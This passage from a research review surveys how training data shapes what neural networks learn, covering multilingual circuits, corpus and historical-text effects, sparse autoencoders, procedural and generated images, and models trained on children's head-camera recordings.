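English marks the past tense on the verb, as in "walk" and "walked", but Chinese does not. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to look for language-specific parts of a single multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B. They gave it prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" in both languages.

One group of attention heads, which copies the verb, mattered in both languages. Another group, which promotes past-tense forms, was often active in English but not in Chinese. Disabling the feed-forward part of the last few layers reduced the share of sentences for which the model's top prediction was correct from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese.

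The copying heads are not evidence that separate models would converge, because both languages had to use the same weights in one model. The English-specific parts are more relevant, since a model trained only on Chinese would not benefit from learning when to add "-ed", even if it had other things in common with an English model.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that grammar also affects how similar the representations of separate models are. The CKA between their English and German models was 0.82, compared with 0.64 between Chinese and Arabic. Of the factors they tested, syntactic distance between languages best predicted CKA, with a correlation of −0.64. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 36 pairs come from nine models and so are not independent, and because languages with different grammar often also differ in script and in what people write about.

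### Different corpora in one language

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints of English models in *LLMs on the Line* to separate the effect of the corpus from that of the language. They trained models with two architectures, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (not a transformer), on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (a filtered web crawl) and a version of The Pile (a mixture of sources) without copyrighted text. They also included published models.

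They measured each checkpoint's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct text. For each training setup, they plotted the loss on one dataset, $L_x$, against the loss on another, $L_y$. The points followed a curve:

$$L_y\approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus can reach on the two datasets, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. More training moves a model along its curve. Changing the corpus moves it to a different curve, while changing the architecture has little effect. These are the losses of models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training:

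| Training text | Architecture | Loss on The Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.89 | 2.90 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 4.02 | 2.90 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama | 4.05 | 3.29 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 4.13 | 3.31 | 5.04 |

Models trained on The Pile predict it best, as expected, so the exam questions are a more informative test. On those questions, changing the corpus altered the loss by as much as 3.1, while changing the architecture altered it by at most 0.3. Model size, context length and the optimiser settings tested made almost no difference to the curves. Some published Llama models departed from the expected curve, perhaps because they use the same weights to encode tokens and to predict them.

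These results concern behaviour. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures may also learn very similar representations from the same text, but leave this as an open question. Equal losses don't show this, because two models can have the same average loss while making mistakes on different words. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiment, models with different seeds diverged even as they all improved.

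### Historical and filtered text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's list of models, it was trained on 260 billion tokens and has a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute. The pair is well suited to a controlled comparison of representations. For instance, a "computer" in 1930 was usually a person who did calculations, so a researcher could test whether the pre-1931 model represents the word more like "clerk" than like "machine".

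Most published tests of historical models measure their outputs instead. *Introducing talkie* reports how surprising later news events are to the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several such models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and finds that they predict the descriptions less well when the events date from around the models' cutoff dates or later. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that historical models were the best at giving high probability to answers that fit the period, but that commercial models were better at writing such answers.

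Even the apparent effect of a cutoff needs a control. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on year-by-year histories of events before and after its cutoff of 1840. As expected, the text became harder for the model to predict in later years. But it also became harder to predict for models of older text without that cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test work. Series of historical models that differ mainly in date could help. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

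*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one trained on C4 and the other on a mixture containing 25% text from the forum 4chan, which has far more abuse. Linear probes on the attention heads recognised toxic text more accurately in the second model. Removing toxic text from a corpus can therefore leave a model with a poorer representation of toxicity. This fits the evidence that language models represent frequent facts more linearly, though differences in slang, topics and style between 4chan and C4 may also have contributed.

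Tests of outputs show that filtering some kinds of content has more effect than filtering others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on hazardous biology did worse on questions about it. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions did not close the gap, so the models probably lacked knowledge of the subject rather than practice with the format. In *Under the Influence* (2026), removing the text that supported particular facts had a much smaller effect than removing the evidence for points of language. The full model had learned 52 of the 601 facts supported by one corpus, and 261 of the 3,221 supported by Wikipedia, that the filtered model had not. These shares understate the effect on the facts the full models had learned, because those models had not learned all the supported facts.

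### When the tool has its own training data

A researcher might want to list the features of a newspaper model and a historical model and see which ones they share. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines it as

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

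where $h$ is the language model's activation vector and $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero, so that a few features explain each activation.

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the text used to produce the activations it learns from. Suppose that leaving out a feature adds 1 to the squared error whenever the feature is present. If the feature responds to a legal term that makes up one token in 100,000 of ordinary web text, leaving it out adds an average of only 0.00001 per token. In a collection of contracts where the term is one token in 500, leaving it out adds 0.002, or 200 times as much. An autoencoder that can learn only a limited number of features might therefore find this one when trained on contracts and miss it when trained on web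 text, even though the language model is the same.

The geometry of common features can make this worse. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers a feature whose values form a continuous shape, such as a circle. An autoencoder can keep reducing its error by covering the shape with more and more directions, which may leave too few for rarer features.

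If researchers train one autoencoder on the newspaper model reading newspapers and another on the historical model reading old books, the two lists of features could differ even if the models' representations were identical. Giving both models the same text removes this problem but creates a milder one, because the text will be more like one model's training data than the other's. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains the autoencoder on text that the language model generates, to avoid external datasets. This may describe each model better, but a comparison of two models would again use different text for each.

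Sparse autoencoders can also learn largely different features when only the random seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used different seeds to train autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same text. Only 30% of the features were shared. If autoencoders for two different language models also shared 30% of their features, that would not be evidence that the models differ.

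Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activations well and still find different features when retrained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructs activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but that finding the same features again takes much more data. A fair comparison of two language models would therefore use the same large body of text for both, train several autoencoders on each model, and count only the differences between the models that exceed those between autoencoders for the same model.

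## Can a network learn to see without natural images?

When a program draws every training image, the experimenter controls the training distribution completely. They can add one property at a time, such as sharp edges or natural-looking colours, and see which ones produce a useful representation. This is harder with real collections of text or photographs, which differ from each other in many ways at once. Program-drawn images are also a more drastic change from ordinary photographs than satellite or cell images, which still show real things, or stylised images, which keep the outlines of photographed objects.

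Procedural images come from short programs that use no photographs. Researchers train a network on these images, then test it on photographs. They may fine-tune the network, which means training all its weights further on labelled photographs, or freeze it and train only a linear probe, so that the photographs can't change the representation.

### Fractals that come with labels

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, used fractals, which repeat their own structure at smaller scales, as ferns do. Their program makes a category of fractal as follows:

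1. Choose a number of transformations, from 2 to 8.
2. For each transformation, draw six numbers $a$ to $f$ at random between −1 and 1. The transformation moves a point $(x,y)$ to $(ax+by+e,\ cx+dy+f)$.
3. Give each transformation a probability proportional to its determinant, $ad-bc$, which measures how much it enlarges or shrinks areas.
4. Start at any point, pick a transformation at random, apply it and draw a dot where the point lands. Repeat this about 200,000 times.
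5. Keep the numbers as a new category if the dots fill enough of the picture. A threshold of about 10% worked well.
6. Make more images of the same category by multiplying some of the numbers by factors between 0.2 and 1.8.

For example, suppose the transformations are $(\frac{x}{2},\frac{y}{2})$, $(\frac{x}{2}+\frac12,\frac{y}{2})$ and $(\frac{x}{2}+\frac14,\frac{y}{2}+\frac12)$. Each moves a point halfway towards one corner of a triangle. The second takes (0.4, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.4). After thousands of steps, the dots form a triangle made of three half-sized copies of itself.

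The network learns to name the category of each image. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) defines an image as $x=F(\theta,s)$ and its label as $y=\theta$, where the formula $F$ generates the image from parameters $\theta$ and a random seed $s$. Because the parameters that generate an image also serve as its label, the labels are always correct and need no manual annotation.

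Kataoka and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on different images and then fine-tuned them on photographs:

| First trained on | CIFAR-100 | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 62.7% | 58.9% | 76.1% |
| 1,000 categories of fractal | 75.7% | 58.9% | 70.3% |
| 10,000 categories of fractal | 77.3% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 76.9% | 78.6% | 71.4% |
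| ImageNet | 84.6% | 85.8% | – |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, pre-training on fractals was as useful as pre-training on Places, a set of real photographs of scenes. But both lowered accuracy on ImageNet, perhaps because ImageNet has enough labelled photographs for a network to learn from scratch.

The number of categories mattered more than the number of images in each. Going from 16 to 1,000 categories raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16.0 points, while going from 16 to 1,000 images per category raised it by 8.9. The choice of formula mattered too. Fractals did better than smooth random noise (71.1%) or random curves (68.1%). *How to Sample High Quality 3D Fractals for Action Recognition Pre-Training?* (2026) cites a later dataset of concentric waves that came close to real photographs with one-fourteenth as many images.

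The network's early layers learned features from fractals that also suited photographs, but its later layers learned features too specific to fractals. When Kataoka and colleagues froze the first two of its five stages before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 72.0%. Freezing the first four reduced it to 56.2%, which is worse than training from scratch.

### Noise that resembles photographs

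Any image is a sum of waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture to fine detail. In photographs, the strength of a wave falls with its frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1, so doubling the frequency roughly halves the strength. In pure random noise, all frequencies are equally strong. Photographs also have sharp edges where one object hides another.

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, built these properties into artificial images. One method starts with random noise and adjusts its frequencies to follow the power law. Another version also controls the mix of colours and the distribution of local detail. A second method, called dead leaves, layers random shapes until they cover the image. According to *VibrantLeaves* (2025), this produces sharp edges and detail at every scale. A third method generates images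 with an untrained StyleGAN, a network designed to produce realistic images. The researchers first set its random weights to produce fine detail, then made that detail sparser, then gave it consistent orientations.

They trained ResNet-50s on 1.3 million images of each kind, using a contrastive objective similar to SimCLR's, and tested the frozen networks on ImageNet. Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, repeated the test with 21,000 short programs that people had posted online, each of which draws its own moving pattern of shapes and textures:

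| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Noise with controlled frequencies, colours and detail | 35.3% |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 38.1% |
| Four kinds of artificial image together | 40.1% |
| 21,000 programs | 30.3% |
| 21,000 programs, with images blended | 44.8% |
| Places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | 67.5% |

Places is the fairer comparison, because the other network trained on photographs used the same kind as the test. The network trained on the best procedural images scored about ten times as high as one with random weights, but 11 points below the one trained on Places.

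In a smaller experiment with 100 ImageNet categories, a network trained to predict the fractals' labels scored 26.5%, while one trained with a contrastive objective, which ignores the labels, scored 33.1%. Ignoring the labels therefore doesn't fully explain the poor results from training on fractals.

### Which properties mattered?

The right frequencies helped, but they were not enough for high accuracy. Across about twenty datasets, Baradad and colleagues found only a weak correlation between accuracy and a dataset's frequency exponent, $\alpha$, although values between 1.4 and 1.7 seemed to be best. Accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.57, with how similar a dataset's colours were to those of photographs. Adding sharp edges was not enough either, since dead leaves images have both edges and natural-like frequencies but scored lowest of the artificial images in the table. The type of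 edge also affected which features the network learned. When all the leaves were upright squares, the network responded only to horizontal and vertical patterns.

Diversity predicted accuracy better than realism did. Baradad and colleagues measured precision, roughly the share of artificial images that resemble some real photograph, and recall, roughly the share of photographs that resemble some artificial image. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with recall and −0.67 with precision. Scenes from a video game engine, for example, can look realistic but cover only a small part of what photographs show. Realism still helped slightly among datasets with similar recall, where accuracy and precision had a correlation of 0.22.

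These correlations come from a small number of datasets that differed in several ways at once. The programs allowed a more direct test, in which Baradad and colleagues kept the number of images at 100,000 and varied how many programs produced them. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs and was still rising at 21,000. Using 200 times as many images from the same programs raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 44.8% to 45.2%. The variety of image-generating processes therefore matters much more than the number of images, at least at this scale.

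A network can still learn the wrong features from diverse images. Images from different programs were easy to tell apart by simple cues such as background colour, so the network could do most of the contrastive task without learning much about shape. Averaging six images from different programs made these shortcuts less useful and raised accuracy from 30.3% to 44.8%. Similar blending lowered the score for untrained StyleGAN images from 38.1% to 31.7%, so blending does not always help.

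Photographs influenced the design of the training data, even though the networks never trained on any. Baradad and colleagues chose the frequencies and edges because earlier researchers had measured them in photographs. They also used similarity to ImageNet to decide how to blend the program images.

The gap also depends on the test images. On specialised images, such as medical scans and aerial photographs, the network trained on blended program images averaged 84.1%, compared with 84.2% for the one trained on Places and 54.3% for the one with random weights. Scene photographs are not much like medical scans, so training on them may give little advantage here.

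### Separating perception from knowledge

A linear probe is still trained on photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) removed this step in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, so that none of the system's weights depended on real images. They trained a small vision transformer on procedural images, then used it to compute representations of labelled photographs, which they stored in a memory. To classify a new photograph, the system finds its nearest neighbours in the memory and picks their most common label. This separates perception, the network's ability to judge which images are alike, from knowledge of what things are called, which is held in the memory. Because no weights were trained on the photographs, deleting one from the memory removes it from the system completely.

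They also changed how the images were blended. Instead of averaging whole images, they divided one program's image into regions by colour and used those regions as a mask for joining two others. Accuracy on ImageNet was 30.7% with raw program images, 35.5% with averaging, 35.4% with masks and 37.9% with both. These are the results for the best version:

| Training images | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds | Food |
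|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.8% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Procedural | 37.9% | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% |
| Places | 47.3% | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% |

Training on procedural images worked better than training on Places for telling apart kinds of flowers or birds. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the Places network used some of its capacity to represent associations between parts of scenes, which don't help distinguish flowers. A network trained on procedural images also matched human judgements of which two pictures are more alike 82.4% of the time, within a percentage point of the Places network's rate.

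The procedural network seems to do worse on ImageNet because it hasn't learned which parts belong to the same object. A network trained on photographs learns to represent the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel similarly because they are parts of one object, even though they look different. The procedural network represents them differently because its training images included no wheels. A search for neighbours of a dial in its representations may return pictures of other things with similar-looking regions.

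The memory can't fix this, because it can supply the name "dial", but the similarity between the dial's hand and its face depends on the network's weights. So some knowledge about the world is part of the geometry of the representation, and a system whose weights are never trained on real images lacks it.

### Training on generated photographs

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion are trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so the images they generate reflect a version of that distribution. *FDSML* (2026), which trains networks on images made from formulas, treats such generators as a separate category because they depend on real images and may inherit those images' biases. Successfully training a network on generated photographs is therefore not evidence that it can learn to see without natural images.

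Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured how useful these images are as their number grows. They trained classifiers on images generated from ImageNet's category names or captions and tested them on real photographs. Between 125,000 and 4 million images, the loss $L$ followed a power law in the number of images $D$:

$$L\propto D^{-k}$$

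A larger $k$ means extra images help more. Doubling the dataset lowers the loss by 19% if $k$ is 0.3, but by only 7% if $k$ is 0.1. Generated images had a smaller $k$ than real ones, mainly because the generators could not draw some categories correctly, and adding more incorrect images does not help much.

The difference in $k$ was smaller for CLIP models, but a large gap in accuracy remained. These are averages over 15 datasets:

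| Captions | Generated images | Real images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 16 million | 33.9% | 49.8% | 51.9% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

A model trained on 371 million generated images did slightly worse than one trained on 16 million real images. Adding generated images to real ones helped most when there were few captions, though the combined set also had two images per caption instead of one.

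Classifiers trained on enough generated images could outperform those trained on ImageNet photographs at recognising sketches and other renditions. The advantage was larger when the prompts came from CLIP's 80 templates, some of which describe drawings. This fits the evidence that CLIP recognises drawings largely because its web training data contains them. The generator was also trained on images in those styles, so it could reproduce them in the classifiers' training data.

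Much larger collections of generated images can produce strong representations. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) used 600 million images generated from 150 million synthetic captions, and its base-sized vision transformer reached 85.8% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. But a generator may add little beyond its own training data. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that relevant real images retrieved from the generator's training set work significantly better than generated ones. It attributed the difference to generated images that contain visual artefacts or show the wrong thing.

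More realistic generators have not solved the problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s on images of 200 ImageNet categories from thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts were just category names, newer generators tended to produce worse training data, even though they followed prompts better. Their images clustered in a narrow, attractive part of the real distribution, and their texture and fine detail were less accurate than their overall structure. Detailed prompts helped, but the researchers wrote these using captions for the real training photographs, which would not normally be available. The procedural images that were realistic but lacked diversity also made poor training data.

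### Learning from sequences of symbols

A network can even benefit from data that are not images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave vision transformers a short warm-up on sequences of brackets before ordinary training on photographs. The transformer had to fill in missing closing brackets, which requires tracking which brackets are still open. When the warm-up took up 1% of the training budget, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. In a separate test, the warm-up let a network match standard training while processing 28% fewer images, counting repeats.

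They varied the sequences to find out which structure helped:

| Warm-up | Example | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5% |
| Nested brackets | `([])` | 72.0% |
| Crossing brackets | `([)]` | 70.1% |
| Repeated strings | `abcabc` | 66.4% |
| Nested brackets in shuffled order | – | 67.2% |

Shuffling the brackets removed the benefit, so their order must matter. Most of the gain came from the last third of the layers, whereas with fractals the early layers transferred best. A warm-up on the same number of fractals was less effective, raising accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 points and lowering it on CIFAR-100. But that comparison discarded the layer that first processes image patches, which may be where fractals help most.

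Training on brackets may help mainly by providing better starting weights. A method that sets the attention weights to resemble those of trained networks, without using any training data, raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 for brackets. The network still learned from photographs afterwards, so the gain is evidence that abstract structure can prepare a network to see, but it doesn't show that such structure can replace images.

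The idea came from language models. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a formal language and then on about 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. It needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as a model trained only on text. They argue that a formal language transfers well if it has the kinds of dependencies found in natural language and is simple enough for a transformer to learn. Attention heads that developed on the formal language were still important for grammar after the model was trained on text. Formal languages with crossing brackets worked best for language models, but vision models did best with nested brackets.

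Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, instead used grids of symbols in which a small random network repeatedly updates each cell based on its neighbours. Training on 164 million tokens of this data before training on language improved language modelling by up to 6%. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that different kinds of procedural data improve different skills, and that transferring only some of the layers can increase the benefit.

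In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on how much these methods help. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement from cellular automata, but it disappeared when they gave the token embeddings much smaller random starting values, which helped the ordinary model more. Adding synthetic data to a fixed amount of text still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with 1 billion. When total compute was held equal, training partly on synthetic data never gave a lower loss than training only on text. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens of text worked better than using synthetic data.

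The models also forgot what they had learned from the synthetic data once training switched to text. Mixing synthetic data with text throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve language modelling. Transfer may have been weak because Stern and colleagues, like earlier researchers, discarded the synthetic vocabulary's embeddings before training on text. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) avoids this by writing its synthetic task in the language model's own vocabulary, so that every weight can carry over.

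## What can a network learn from what one child sees and hears?

A young child's everyday surroundings are repetitive, with the same people, toys and furniture in a few rooms. Researchers can train networks on a sample of this experience, recorded from the child's point of view, and test which representations it supports. The samples are tiny compared with web datasets, so these experiments also test how well a small, narrow training set can work.

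### How much of a childhood do the recordings contain?

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by infants aged 6 to 32 months for about two hours a week. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, count 472 hours of video: 194 from child S, 141 from child A and 137 from child Y. That is about 40 days of waking life. They estimate that matching a child's experience would take roughly a hundred times as much.

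*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAYCam's videos have low resolution, motion blur and a narrow vertical view that often misses what the child is holding. The BabyView collection used a better camera and began with 868 hours from 31 families. By 2026 it had grown to 2,701 hours from 51 children, according to *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The BabyView project's *Dataset* page gives a target of 4,000 hours, about as long as one child is awake in a year.

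*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes much denser recording of 17 infants in 15 homes, for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. The project collected about 1.18 million hours of raw recordings. That is far more hours than the infants lived in total during the project, so several devices must have recorded each home at once.

The head-camera collections cover a narrow range of lives. SAYCam's three children were all first-borns with academic parents. In 24 of the first 31 BabyView families, at least one parent had a graduate degree, and most of the filming took place indoors at home. The video is also very repetitive. To reduce the repetition, *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used only one two-second clip from every two minutes of child S's video, leaving about 35,000 frames for training. Even without such thinning, BabyView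 provides 9.7 million frames at one per second, while DINOv3 trained on about 175 times as many web images.

### Vision from one child's video

Orhan and Lake trained networks on each child's video separately, without labels. Their main network was a vision transformer trained with DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3. They froze the network and tested it on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places or outlining objects in a picture. They then divided each score by that of the same network trained on ImageNet:

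| Training data | Average score relative to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| 200 hours of Kinetics (short YouTube clips) | 74.5% |
| All three SAYCam children | 70.2% |
| Child S | 69.7% |
| 10% of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Child A | 66.5% |
| 200 hours of Ego4D (adults' head cameras) | 65.6% |
| Child Y | 64.5% |
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |

The standard errors were 6 to 8 points for most of these averages, so the small differences are unreliable. The network trained on child S was not clearly better than the one trained on a similar amount of video from adults. A child's viewpoint may have advantages that these tests miss, but it had no large effect on the average.

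Orhan and Lake sampled Child S's video at five frames per second, which gave about 3.5 million frames, while 10% of ImageNet is about 128,000 photographs. By this measure, it took about 27 frames of home video to match one photograph. Adding video from the other two children more than doubled the number of frames but raised the score by only half a point, whereas using all of ImageNet instead of 10% raised it by 30 points. One likely reason for the difference is that each new photograph shows a different scene, while most new frames show a familiar kind of room. The tests also favour ImageNet, because several use ImageNet photographs or similar ones and only one uses frames from a child's video.

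The network trained on child S still learned some broad categories. Orhan and Lake averaged its representations of the photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and plotted the averages. Dogs, birds, vehicles, musical instruments, food and clothing tended to form separate clusters, a pattern that was weak or absent in an untrained network. In the trained network's representations, the nearest neighbours of an elephant were dogs, primates and other mammals, while those of a thatched roof were rolls of hay, which have a similar texture.

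The representations also contained information about where things were. Orhan and Lake trained a linear classifier to name what a frame showed, then used its weights to find which parts of the frame had contributed most to the answer. These parts often matched the object, such as the cat or the basket, even though neither the network nor the classifier had been given object locations in training. The method did worse on small objects and often included neighbouring surfaces.

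This network gave more weight to backgrounds and less to objects than the ImageNet network did. It also did worse on a test that shows familiar objects against new backgrounds. Networks trained on small subsets of ImageNet had a similar weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need to see objects against many backgrounds to learn to separate the two. At home, the high chair and the kitchen floor nearly always appear together, so training does little to make a network represent them separately.

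### Linking words to objects

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added speech. They used 61 hours of video from child S, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They estimate that this covers about 1% of the child's waking hours. Their model, CVCL, learned to match each frame to the utterance spoken at the time, using a contrastive objective like CLIP's. They had already trained its vision network on the same child's video without labels, and its language network averaged the vectors of the words in each utterance.

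To test the model, they gave it a word and four frames from the child's video and checked whether it picked the right one. Guessing would score 25%. The test covered 22 things and places, such as balls, cars and the kitchen:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% |
| CVCL with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% |
| CVCL with an untrained vision network | 38.0% |
| CLIP | 66.7% |
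| Linear probe trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% |

The control model in the second row saw the same frames and words as CVCL but did no better than guessing, so CVCL's success depended on which words went with which frames. The third row is evidence that CVCL also needed a useful visual representation.

On images from the child's own surroundings, CVCL scored within about five points of CLIP, which had far more training data but none from those surroundings. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, CVCL scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. CVCL picked the right photograph more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 kinds. It had learned much more about how words apply in this child's surroundings than about how they apply elsewhere.

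Some of CVCL's errors came from what the family talked about. People mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so CVCL associated the word with sand. Its representations of images and words still had some structure in common. Across the 22 concepts, the similarities between images had a correlation of 0.37 with the similarities between the corresponding words.

One objection is that CVCL's task was easier than a child's. CVCL learned from written words with clear boundaries instead of a stream of sound, and it could go through the same data repeatedly. It also benefited from the child's choices about what to look at and play with. Vong and colleagues accept that children may also use social cues or built-in assumptions about words, but they claim that a model can make real progress without them.

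The result might also have depended on this particular child. To test this, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcripts to train separate models on data from each of the three SAYCam children. On a similar test with 41 categories, the best accuracy was about 51% for child S, 49% for child Y and 43% for child A. Child A's score may be lower because the parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view. Using a transformer for the language network made little difference.

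### More data, more variety or better visual features?

Vong and Lake also trained the model on about 3.5 times as much video from the same child, S, and accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.2%. The family, the transcription method and the model stayed the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the amount of data. The room for improvement may have been small, since even CLIP scored only 66.7% on this test.

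Frank and colleagues used a larger dataset, with 2,441 hours of English-language BabyView video from 48 children. They tested models like CVCL on white-background photographs of 60 kinds of object. The best model, which used a frozen vision network trained on 1.7 billion web images, scored 81.6%. Models with vision networks trained only on BabyView frames did far worse at every amount of data, though they beat chance with enough data.

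The reason the BabyView networks did worse is not obvious, because their representations could be used to sort the test photographs by category almost perfectly. That check was lenient, since it compared each photograph with a category average that included the photograph itself. But the web-trained networks also did better on frames from held-out BabyView videos, even though the BabyView networks had seen those frames in training. Frank and colleagues conclude that the web-trained representations are more useful for interpreting cluttered household scenes. Both kinds of network used DINOv3 and the same transformer designs, but their training images differed in number, variety and subject matter, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

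Changing how many children the frame–utterance pairs came from, while keeping the number of pairs fixed, made almost no difference. But this test used only a vision network already trained on web data, which is far more varied than recordings from 48 homes could be. A vision network that had to learn from the same recordings might benefit much more from extra homes.

Whether people were talking about something in view mattered a great deal. Frank and colleagues used Gemini, a commercial AI model, to judge whether each utterance referred to something visible in its frame, and it selected only 10% of the pairs. Training on those alone raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%. Removing them from the full set reduced accuracy sharply, while removing an equal number of similar but irrelevant pairs slightly improved it. A small fraction of the data was therefore the most useful for learning object names.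 But the selection relied on a model that had learned word meanings from far more data than a child receives. Frank and colleagues note that relevance was also a key factor in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which tested related models.

The models improved gradually with more data, starting from small amounts, whereas children know few of the tested words at age one and then learn very quickly during their second year.

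### Learning from speech alone

Frank and colleagues also compared the models' word vectors with adults' judgements of how closely pairs of nouns are related. The correlation was 0.31 for the best visual model and 0.45 for Word2Vec embeddings learned from the same utterances without images. The speech alone therefore contains a lot of information about meaning.

The best-known project on learning language from limited text is the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train language models on 10 million to 100 million words. Long and colleagues point out that its text is meant to approximate what a ten-year-old could have received and includes sources such as Wikipedia. Vong and colleagues cite a figure of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, so a child would need at least 14 years to hear 100 million. A BabyLM model's success is therefore weak evidence of what speech to young children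 can teach.

Long and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on 2 million words (including speaker labels) from each of three sources, BabyView, SAYCam and CHILDES, the last of which is a collection of hand-transcribed conversations with children. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar and used words a child might know. All the models did better than chance. The BabyView transcripts were about as useful for learning grammar as the other sources, even though they were produced automatically and had a word error rate of 35% in a hand-checked sample.

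Since the amount of text was the same, this experiment isolates the effect of the source. But all three sources consist largely of talk to or around young children, so the comparison can't show whether child-directed text helps or hurts. A fair test would add an equally long sample of conversation between adults. Vong and Lake cite earlier research in which networks learned some grammar and meaning from child-directed speech alone.

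### Does it help to start with poor vision?

Newborns see a blurry world with little colour or contrast, and their vision takes years to mature, which changes the order in which they receive visual information. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this development with ordinary photographs instead of a child's recordings. They reviewed measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and changed the training images to match, with each pass through the data representing a few months of life.

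Blur decreased with simulated age. For colour, they mixed each photograph with a grey copy:

$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}}+S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

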